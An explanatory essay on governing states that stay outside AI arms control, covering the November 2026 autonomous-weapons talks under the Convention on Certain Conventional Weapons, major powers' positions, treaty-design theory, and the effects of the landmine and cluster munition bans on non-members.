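# Managing major powers that stay outside an AI arms-control regime

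## AI arms-control rules and the major powers outside them

Arms control is an agreement among states to limit which weapons they build, how many they keep, where they place them or how they use them. States pursue it to make war less likely, to limit the damage if war comes, and to save money. Enemies can agree to such limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the best-known agreements, which covered their nuclear missiles. Since the mid-2010s governments have discussed whether to apply arms control to artificial intelligence (AI), and the states with the most advanced programmes have been among the least willing to accept binding limits.

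When a major power stays outside the rules, other states can wait for it to change its mind, or they can manage it. Managing it means influencing its conduct, or limiting the harm it does, without its legal consent to the rules.

A regime is the set of rules, institutions and expectations that a group of states accepts on one subject, whether or not they are written into a treaty. A treaty binds only its parties, the states that have formally consented to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. A political commitment is a promise between governments that has no legal force. An outsider is a major power that has not accepted the rules in question, even if it sits in the forum that discusses them. For example, the United States and Russia both have seats in the main forum on autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they used those seats to prevent treaty negotiations.

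### Four activities

AI arms control could cover at least four activities, which have little in common apart from the technology.

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited by the legal news service Jurist. Activists say armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

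AI that advises commanders sorts intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action, but a person still gives the order. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) distinguishes these targeting aids from weapons that attack without further human approval. A rule on autonomous weapons would not cover these aids, even when an officer approves each proposal within seconds.

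Nuclear command, control and communications are the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. States could use AI at many points in this system well before the launch decision, for instance to analyze early-warning data.

Training the most capable general-purpose models differs from the other activities that AI arms-control rules might cover. Companies do most of it, in commercial data centres, and the product is not a weapon, though armed forces can put it to military use. Proposals to limit it often cap training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

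### Rules in force and rules on offer

No treaty in force limits any of the four. States are still bound by international humanitarian law, the law of war, under which attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. This law applies to every weapon, and nobody in the debate denies that it applies to autonomous ones, but they disagree about whether it is enough. According to Jurist, a majority of the governments at the November 2026 talks held that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

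The closest thing to binding law on training AI models is a regional law, the European Union's AI Act. It places duties on companies that offer very large models in the EU market, but it exempts military uses and does not cap training. The only arrangement between governments is a channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents. Agreements against superintelligence have been proposed, but no major power has accepted one.

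Most of the rest consists of political commitments. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which it described in a paper for the United Nations the following year as ten foundational measures for the full range of military applications. A series of summits on military AI has produced further texts. At the latest, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, governments issued a declaration that affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages testing, training and clear chains of command. Of the 85 states attending, 35 endorsed it at first. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not endorse it, even though it has no legal force and its contents are fairly mild. The United States had endorsed the text of the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

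UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind states on matters like these either, but they put each government's view on record. In December 2025, the Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The most recent vote was on 29 October 2026 in the First Committee, which handles disarmament texts before they go to the full Assembly. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states favoured a call to advance to negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons, 9 abstained, and 5 voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

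Some of the 163 states that voted for the resolution may not want a treaty, because in diplomacy an "instrument" is any agreed text, binding or not. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which has an incentive to count generously, recorded 98 states at the November talks as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. It puts general support worldwide at 130.

States divide differently over nuclear command. In its first resolution on the subject, the Assembly demands that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the wording. The First Committee approved the resolution in 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly passed it on 1 December. According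 to the United Nations summary of the committee vote, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, all but China, India and Pakistan.

The American explanation suggests that the six votes against the resolution on AI in nuclear command were objections to the General Assembly setting rules at all, rather than support for handing nuclear weapons to machines. On a broader 2025 resolution about military AI, the US delegation objected to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the vote on nuclear command to the same outlook. If that is right, a government could vote no and still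 keep humans in charge of its own arsenal. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, held back by rivalry and by the divide between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

| Activity | Binding rules | Political commitments and resolutions | On offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | General law of war | Political Declaration; A Coruña declaration; Assembly resolutions | A text due by 2028, legal form undecided |
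| AI that advises commanders | General law of war | Political Declaration; A Coruña declaration | No treaty talks |
| AI in nuclear command | No specific rule | Assembly resolution of December 2025 | No treaty talks |
| Training of the most capable models | No international limit; EU law binds companies in its market | US-China incident channel | Proposals against superintelligence |

### The Seventh Review Conference

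Autonomous weapons are the only one of the four activities on which governments have come close to treaty negotiations. The discussions take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework convention, with general provisions in the main text and rules for particular weapons in separate protocols. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, counts five protocols so far, including those on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. States adopted the most recent in 2003.

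The convention has 128 parties, among them the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. A party accepts each protocol separately, so a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons could not have bound the United States or Russia against their will. But the parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that one objection can stop a text. The United States and Russia could therefore keep other countries from adopting the new rules within the convention, even though either could have stayed out of the protocol and let the others go ahead.

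In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". From 2024 the group worked through successive drafts under a Dutch chair. Forty-two countries declared in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the opening of the group's final session, the chair reminded delegates that their task was to produce those elements, "[n]othing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. The group adopted a set of elements that week, after American and Russian delegates had deleted or softened widely supported provisions.

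Two proposals for the next step appeared in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, suggested fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Both proposals explicitly called for states to negotiate a protocol, which is binding on those that accept it.

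The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute about the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

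*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording then weakened. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relies on hearsay for some of what happened in private, so his judgements deserve more caution than his account of the successive texts.

By his account, a clear majority supported the proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that not everyone has accepted. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another heavily qualified sentence suggested that the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law. On Friday afternoon, the term "framework protocol" appeared. Nobody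 seemed able to explain it, since the convention is already a framework.

During the night the majority gave way in stages. The proposed framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and no presumption. By about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which was already no longer a mandate for a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly claimed that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

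The parties adopted that version on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the compromise a "significant step forward". They had some grounds for this, since the old mandate covered elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself and has an end date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told reporters that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The compromise is clearly weaker than the October proposals, because any single party can now object to the content in the expert group and object again when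 the parties decide on the legal form.

### What the major powers say

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards summarises, the United States proposed five more years of work in the expert group, leading to a non-binding instrument. It argued that existing law already applies, and that governments could adopt voluntary rules faster and revise them as technology changes. It added that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. The last claim may well be true of some systems, but it is not an argument against a rule aimed at others. The United States also warned against separate legal regimes that would apply only to the states that ratify a treaty, but every protocol to the convention works that way, including those the United States has joined. American policy has hardened since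 2023, when the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

Russia has been more consistent. Its delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that it would vote against that first resolution, according to the United Nations record of the meeting, and it has continued to oppose such texts. Russia holds that the law of war already governs autonomous technologies. In a 2024 working paper, it argued that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests by consensus. In practice, Russia and the United States differed in how they negotiated. At Geneva, the United States offered an alternative, while Russia fought over procedure and single words until the text no longer committed anyone to anything.

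Israel also opposes legally binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), and voted with Russia and the United States in October 2026. It has long argued in the expert group that the law of war is sufficient and that autonomy can help armed forces comply with it.

India's position is harder to classify. It voted against the 2023 resolution alongside Russia, and has maintained that the subject belongs in the convention and that a binding instrument would be premature. Yet it was not among the five opponents of the October 2026 text, which asked the convention itself to move to negotiations. That is more consistent with its stated view about the forum than with a change of mind about a treaty.

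China's position is the one that outsiders to the talks most often misreport, because Beijing has spoken in favour of a ban. In 2018 it told the expert group that it wanted a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons; it did not propose to forbid their development. What such a ban would cover depends on China's definition, which it gave in a working paper of 2022. There it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and listed five features of the unacceptable kind:

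- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings by itself, and can extend its abilities beyond what humans expect.

If a weapon must meet every criterion on this list to be banned, the ban would cover only weapons that hardly any army would want. It would not cover a drone that chooses its own targets but has a working off switch, or one that attacks only tanks. China could sign such a ban and keep building most of what other states mean by autonomous weapons.

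More recent Chinese statements are about process. In a working paper for the convention's annual meeting, China (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum, supported further discussion in the expert group under its existing mandate, and stressed consensus. It asked for a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns, which is close to the Russian formula. The paper does not define an unacceptable weapon or call for a binding protocol.

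In November 2026, China went along with the mandate to elaborate an instrument by consensus, as every party had to for the decision to pass. It was not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October, and Løvold names only Russia and the United States as having weakened the text. But not objecting is weak evidence of support, since a state in China's position had little reason to object while others were doing so. The unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions that US officials reported after the Shenzhen summit that month does not commit Beijing to a treaty on weapons either.

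### Talks outside the convention

Before the conference ended, some campaigners were calling for a new process outside the convention, in which no single state could block the text. States frustrated with the same convention had already gone outside it to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, in both cases without the United States, Russia or China. The General Assembly is another possible forum because it decides by vote. It held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, but these were not negotiations.

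As of early December 2026, two weeks after the Geneva decision, no group of states has announced treaty talks of this kind. Belgium, one of the seven sponsors of the October proposal, had warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the convention. It is not yet clear whether the seven will now start their own talks or first give the expert group its two years. The group meets again in 2027 under the same consensus rule.

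## The case for managing a major power instead of waiting for its signature

States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons now have two more years to persuade the United States and Russia in the expert group. Whether they should wait depends on what else they could do about a power that refuses.

### Binding, managing and compelling

Binding a state means obtaining its legal consent to a rule, while managing it does not require that consent. Compelling a state means leaving it no real choice, usually by force or the threat of force.

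The United States joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons' protocol on blinding lasers in 2009, so it would break the law if it used a laser weapon designed to blind. Its endorsement of the Seoul summit text on military AI counts as management rather than treaty membership, because Washington broke no obligation when it declined to endorse the next summit's text, though other governments could hold the change against it.

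Managing is harder to distinguish from compelling, because pressure comes in degrees. A government that refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival makes training AI models more expensive for the rival, but the rival can still make its own chips or buy them elsewhere. By contrast, the Allies compelled Germany to sign the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, including its arms limits, by threatening to resume the war.

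Managing a major power can include rewards as well as pressure. Karl Mueller discusses how to dissuade a rival from attacking a country's AI projects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND. He points out that the rival's leaders compare an attack with the status quo, so making the status quo more attractive can work alongside threats. The leaders of a power outside the regime make a similar comparison when they decide whether to hold back.

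### Why powerful states stay out

The most obvious reason major powers stay outside an AI arms-control regime is that they expect to gain from the technology. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the leaders of great powers often treat AI as an arms race in which states that fall behind lose their standing. The state that expects to lead gives up the most by accepting a limit, and McNamara thinks the US government will find the military advantages of leading hard to resist.

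A government that would accept a limit if its rivals kept to it might still refuse because it cannot check whether they do. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike, and AI is used throughout the economy. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would therefore also expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

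Domestic politics can keep a state out even when its government wants to join. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and, as McNamara notes, has never ratified it. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023. Other governments negotiating an AI treaty would know that an American president who wanted to join would probably need the votes of 67 senators.

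Finally, some governments would refuse even a verifiable rule that required no sacrifice from them today, because they do not know what they will want to build later. The American objection to "centralized control" over AI seems to reflect this concern, as does the US preference for voluntary rules that governments can revise quickly.

What might bring a government into the regime depends on which of these reasons is keeping it out. Better inspection might satisfy a government that distrusts its rivals, and a political commitment does not need Senate approval, but either would do little to persuade a government that expects to win the AI race.

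### The argument for managing

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can compel a great power to consent to a treaty.
2. Bringing it in by consensus weakens the text.
3. Other states can influence its conduct without its consent.
4. The members gain more from strict rules now than from weak universal rules later.

The claim about consent is legally sound. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms that treaties bind only their parties, and it voids consent extracted by an unlawful threat of force. By custom, states widely accept that they should keep the agreements they sign, but the economist Barrett (1998) observes in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that no norm requires them to sign.

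Members can still try to make staying out unattractive. The simplest way is to threaten to hold back only if the outsider does too. Barrett works out when such a threat is credible. In the simplest version of the model, each country that holds back loses c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit d, which is smaller than c. If all N countries hold back, each gains Nd − c. If one leaves, the others can carry on and receive (N − 1)d − c each, or give up and receive nothing. They will give up only if (N − 1)d is no larger than c, because otherwise they are better off carrying on.

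Suppose each country that holds back loses 10 by doing so but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. With four countries in the treaty, each gains a net 2. If one leaves, the other three would each lose 1 by carrying on, so they stop. The country that left then gets nothing, so it does better to stay. With five countries, each gains a net 5. If one leaves, the other four still gain 2 each by carrying on, so they do, and the country that left gains 12 without holding back.

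Barrett concludes that a treaty can keep all of the world's 200 or so countries as members only when the gains from cooperating are small. This holds even if every signatory complies perfectly. The model assumes identical countries, unlike real ones, but its reasoning has a consequence for great powers. If the members would do better to continue the treaty without a great power than to end it, they cannot credibly threaten to end it when that power stays out, but they still have a treaty worth keeping.

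Members can also penalize states that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade between parties and non-parties, and nearly every country has joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no such mechanism. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, meaning that members may not carry them out and others may not accept their right to do so. These doubts are presumably greatest for restrictions on the United States or China, which are major trading partners of most potential members. Other states cannot make either country sign, but they can make staying out less attractive.

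The weakening of the Geneva mandate supports the premise about consensus, as do older cases. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe the Mediterranean Plan, an environmental agreement whose negotiators reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, after which pollution increased.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. By this standard, many well-kept treaties are shallow. SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement of 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%, close to what both sides had planned anyway. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. In a model of a two-country tariff agreement, threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough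 to sustain a 5% tariff cut, but the deepest possible cut, about 37%, requires threatening to suspend cooperation forever.

(Downs and colleagues direct their argument against what they call the "managerial school", which holds that treaty members who break rules mostly need help and clearer texts, not punishment. That school is concerned with parties, so its name has little to do with managing outsiders.)

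But wider membership does not always mean weaker rules. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the supposed trade-off to the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If eleven states vote by majority on a single pollution limit, they will adopt the one that the sixth most willing state prefers. If only the five most willing states join, they will adopt the stricter limit that the third most willing prefers. When states can accept different limits, this reason for leaving out the less willing ones no longer applies.

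In Gilligan's example of five states, four emit 1 unit each without a treaty and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five, which asks for a smaller proportional cut from the fifth state, lowers the total to about 2.2. A treaty without the fifth state lowers it only to about 3.5. The other four also cut less in the smaller treaty, because the fifth no longer offers them anything in return. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade agreements, reports that earlier empirical work likewise found little support for the trade-off.

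How far a reluctant state can limit an AI agreement depends largely on the kind of rule. A rule banning weapons that nobody can switch off is the same for every state, so if all must agree, the least willing one determines how much the ban covers. A cap on training compute could give each state its own limit, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for battleship tonnage.

Gilligan's result also assumes that one refusal leaves everyone without a treaty for that round of bargaining, so a reluctant state has a reason to accept if it wants the others to cut. In Geneva, the United States and Russia seemed content with no treaty at all, so they lost little by refusing. Consensus therefore weakens rules on autonomous weapons, but it need not weaken rules where the outsider wants something from the members and can bargain for a limit of its own.

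The premise that other states can influence an outsider without its consent rests mainly on history, including the record of the landmine treaty. Downs and colleagues mostly stress enforcement, but they think changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. For example, most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. But they add that policymakers know little about how to cause such changes deliberately. Outsiders do change course without signing, then, but it is harder to show that other states caused the change.

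### Strict rules for some or weak rules for all

The last premise rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose that two outsiders carry out 70% of a harmful activity and all other states carry out 30%. Negotiators can choose a weak agreement that everyone accepts, which cuts total activity by 10%, or a strict agreement without the outsiders, under which the members cut their own activity by 80%.

| | Outsiders | Members | Total |
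|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Weak universal text | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| Strict text, outsiders unchanged | 70 | 6 | 76 |
| Strict text, outsiders expand by a fifth | 84 | 6 | 90 |

The strict treaty text removes 24% of total activity, more than twice as much as the weak one. But if the outsiders respond by expanding their own activity by a fifth, the strict text loses that advantage. They might expand because members' customers turn to them or because they see a chance to pull ahead. They might instead cut back if they were only keeping up with the members.

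More generally, let s be the members' share of the activity, m the cut they accept, u the universal cut, and e the proportion by which the outsiders expand. The strict text is better when s × m − (1 − s) × e is greater than u. With the same cuts as before, a group that carries out only 12.5% of the activity breaks even only if the outsiders do not expand at all.

This weakens the case for trying to limit the training of the most capable models without the United States and China, whose companies do nearly all of it. If everyone else accounted for 5%, an 80% cut in their share would remove 4% of the total, and even the weak universal text would be better. Vaynman and Volpe, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, also want a small group, but theirs would be a cartel of the leading states and companies, which would set standards that make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones.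 Autonomous weapons are a better candidate for a treaty without the leaders, because many more countries can build or buy them.

The weak text can also achieve more than the 10% cut in the example. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow, and climate negotiations have since confirmed this. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett argues that countries will often do better with the broad but shallow kind if they choose the strictest terms that still keep everyone in. In the example, the broad treaty would be the right choice if everyone could agree on a 25% cut.

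Timing favours the strict text, since a weak text that takes three more years achieves nothing until then. But a new treaty outside the convention would also take time to negotiate. Downs and colleagues ask whether states must sometimes choose between solving a problem and including everyone, and answer "We do not know." Autonomous weapons are the most plausible case for a strict text without the leaders, but nobody has good estimates of the members' share or the outsiders' likely response in that case.

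### Rules that handicap the scrupulous

The arithmetic treats every unit of the activity as equally harmful, but with weapons it also matters who has them. In the example, the members go from 30 units to 6 while the outsiders stay at 70. If the outsiders are the states that the members most fear, a treaty that reduces the total could leave the members less safe.

The states most willing to accept strict rules are likely to be those that would have used the technology carefully anyway. If the leading powers stay out, the rules would stop careful states from using the technology while careless ones gain combat experience, win export customers and set technical standards. Similar reasoning has led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to leave the landmine treaty since late 2025, because Russia never joined it and they may have to fight Russia.

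The strength of the objection depends on what members give up. A nuclear-armed state that keeps humans in charge of launch decisions protects itself from its own machines' errors, whatever its rivals do, so it gives up little by accepting a rule that requires this. A small army might give up more under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, particularly if it is short of soldiers. It would give up less if the treaty still allowed autonomous defences against missiles and drones.

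### The case against any AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject all AI arms control, including treaties that China would sign. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

In their view, China favours AI arms control for two reasons. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. China also trails in the most capable models and the hardware that runs them, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

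They also argue that nobody could verify a limit. One model can draft legal documents and then fraudulent emails, and an inspector would find the same equipment in the same building. Computing time, trained models and engineering talent do not lend themselves to counting and capping as missiles do. (The article discloses that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, with editing by the two authors.)

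Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples support the same argument. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Versailles treaty but lacked the will to respond. The Soviet Union had a poor record of keeping arms agreements, the two writers say, while American institutions ruled out cheating. Atoms for Peace, a 1953 American initiative to share civilian nuclear technology under international oversight, helped some countries' weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should move as fast as possible and deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools, software and expertise.

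Some of this is persuasive. Vaynman and Volpe diagnose the problem of verification in much the same way, and Versailles suggests that detecting a violation achieves little if nobody acts on it. The contrast between honest Americans and cheating rivals is weaker. Downs and colleagues recount that two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the Washington Naval Treaty set a limit of 33,000, although Japan's violations were more systematic. Arms control with Moscow also sometimes worked. The START treaty of 1991 cut strategic warheads by about 40%, though Downs and colleagues suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of that success.

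China's recent conduct also fits poorly with the idea that it wants a treaty to tie down law-abiding rivals. A government with that aim would have had good reason to push for a broad, binding protocol on autonomous weapons, and Beijing has not done so. Dodge and Hochberg argue that an arms-control regime would be hard to enforce, citing chip smuggling and Chinese organisations that rent restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls have to close those same routes, so this evidence counts against denying China chips too.

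The argument about cheating mainly concerns treaties that China joins. If China stays outside and other states watch it, nobody has to rely on its promise. Denial is a way of managing an outsider, so Dodge and Hochberg are rejecting limits on the United States, not the management of China.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. In that case, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, the winner might lose control of such a powerful system, and whoever controlled it could overwhelm democratic checks at home.

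If so, each side should prefer mutual restraint to a race, and should race only if it expects the other to. This is a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Restraint depends on each side being able to check the other, and Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems doubtful while companies train the most capable models in commercial data centres. Katzke and Futerman's argument makes racing look much less attractive than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, but it does not solve the problem of verification.

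### Does managing reward refusal?

If other states offer a holdout information, trade or restraint of their own, it gets some of the benefits of a regime without the obligations. In Gilligan's example, the large polluter is better off outside the treaty than inside it, and in Barrett's five-country model, a country that leaves gets a payoff of 12 instead of 5. Governments still deciding whether to join will notice this advantage, and those that have already joined may question their decision.

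Members can reduce the problem by reserving some benefits for parties, as the Montreal Protocol does with trade. They can make other benefits depend on good behaviour, which fits Mueller's advice that rewards tend to work best when they are ongoing and conditional. But they cannot withhold every benefit from an outsider. If a treaty makes autonomous weapons rarer, for instance, the outsider's soldiers also face fewer of them.

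Waiting for a major power to sign also rewards refusal, possibly more than managing that power does. In Geneva, the United States and Russia obtained a weaker mandate for everyone, and they can still stay out of whatever the expert group produces.

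## How treaties affect states that never join them

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are the best test of whether strict rules can change the conduct of a great power that hasn't joined them. The United States, Russia and China never joined either ban. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibits weapons that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, many of which fail to explode and then act like mines.

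The fullest argument that treaties affect states that never join them comes from the political scientist Adam Bower, in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, published as an article in 2015 and a book in 2017. Bower treats international law as a social practice. He argues that once most governments follow a rule, they start to judge everyone by it, and a government that never accepted the rule ends up explaining its conduct in the rule's terms. Andrea Birdsall's review of the book for E-International Relations contrasts this with the view that treaties without the most powerful states are weak and misguided.

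### Stigma, allies and suppliers

A weapon carries a stigma when using it damages a government's reputation, whether or not the use is legal. Treaty members try to create this stigma by condemning everyone who uses the weapon. For example, a working paper for the September 2026 review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) condemns use "by any actor and under any circumstances". Stigma works only on governments that care what others think, and it may lead them to hide or excuse the weapon instead of giving it up.

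Allies can exert more practical pressure. Members of either treaty may not help anyone else do what that treaty prohibits, so a member's officers planning a joint operation with an outsider have to know what the outsider intends to fire, store or ship. The outsider can keep the weapon, but then it needs separate plans and supply routes. According to Amnesty International USA, every NATO country except the United States belonged to the mine ban in 2020. The United States moved its anti-personnel mines out of stores in Italy, Norway and Spain after those countries joined.

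An outsider can also lose its suppliers because of a treaty. Banks and pension funds in member states may refuse to hold shares in a company that makes the weapon, and the company may decide that a small product line is not worth keeping. Norway's state pension fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 because it made mines. In 2015 the company said it no longer made mines or cluster munitions, although Singapore has joined neither treaty. A year later Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced it would stop making them too, citing falling orders and the political climate.

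### Customary law and the persistent objector

The fourth route is customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. Customary law binds even states that have not signed a treaty, so a treaty rule that became part of it would bind outsiders as well.

In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice accepted that a treaty rule can become customary law, but it set a high threshold. State practice must be "extensive and virtually uniform" and include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. Members' compliance is weak evidence of custom, since they may only be doing what the treaty requires. The best evidence is therefore the conduct of non-members. This makes the process somewhat circular, because a ban comes to bind outsiders largely to the extent that they already observe it.

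Under the persistent objector rule, a state that objects to a new rule of customary international law while it is forming is not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting. The UN's International Law Commission said in 2018 that the state must object clearly, make its objection known to other states and maintain it persistently. Objecting after the rule has formed is too late, and a state cannot exempt itself from the few rules that allow no exceptions, such as the ban on genocide. In the 1951 Fisheries case, the International Court of Justice held that a ten-mile limit on the lines that states draw across their bays could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it.

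Neither weapons ban has clearly become customary law. A large 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross found a customary duty to take particular care when using landmines, but no general prohibition on them.

The United States has also begun to object more clearly to the cluster munition treaty, which the General Assembly supports in a resolution every year. *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2026), the German summary of the latest Cluster Munition Monitor, reports that 138 states voted for the resolution in December 2025, including 25 that are not parties to the treaty. The United States voted against it for the first time, joined only by Russia. If a customary rule against cluster munitions formed, that vote would help the United States show that it had objected, much more than its earlier conduct in the Assembly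 would. Objection to a rule against mines would be harder to show, because in 2014 the White House was looking for solutions that would "ultimately allow us to accede to" the mine ban, according to DoD News (2014).

### What changed after the bans

Members have mostly kept their promises. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), citing the latest Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks of anti-personnel mines, more than 55 million in all. Under the cluster munition treaty, 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million weapons containing 179 million bomblets. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since 2008.

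The treaties' record among non-members is more mixed. The table combines the 2026 findings with older figures from the same monitors and from the Pentagon. The campaigns for the two treaties run the monitors and have an interest in showing that the bans work, but nobody else has counted as consistently.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Governments using them | At least 13 around 2000–01; two in 2006–07; five in the 2026 report | Five from mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
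| Producers | More than 50 states before the ban; about a dozen by the early 2020s | At least 34 states in the past; 18 that still produce them or reserve the right to |
| Transfers | Open trade nearly over by the late 1990s; US mines to Ukraine in 2024 | At least 15 exporting states in the past; US and North Korean weapons recently sent to the war in Ukraine |
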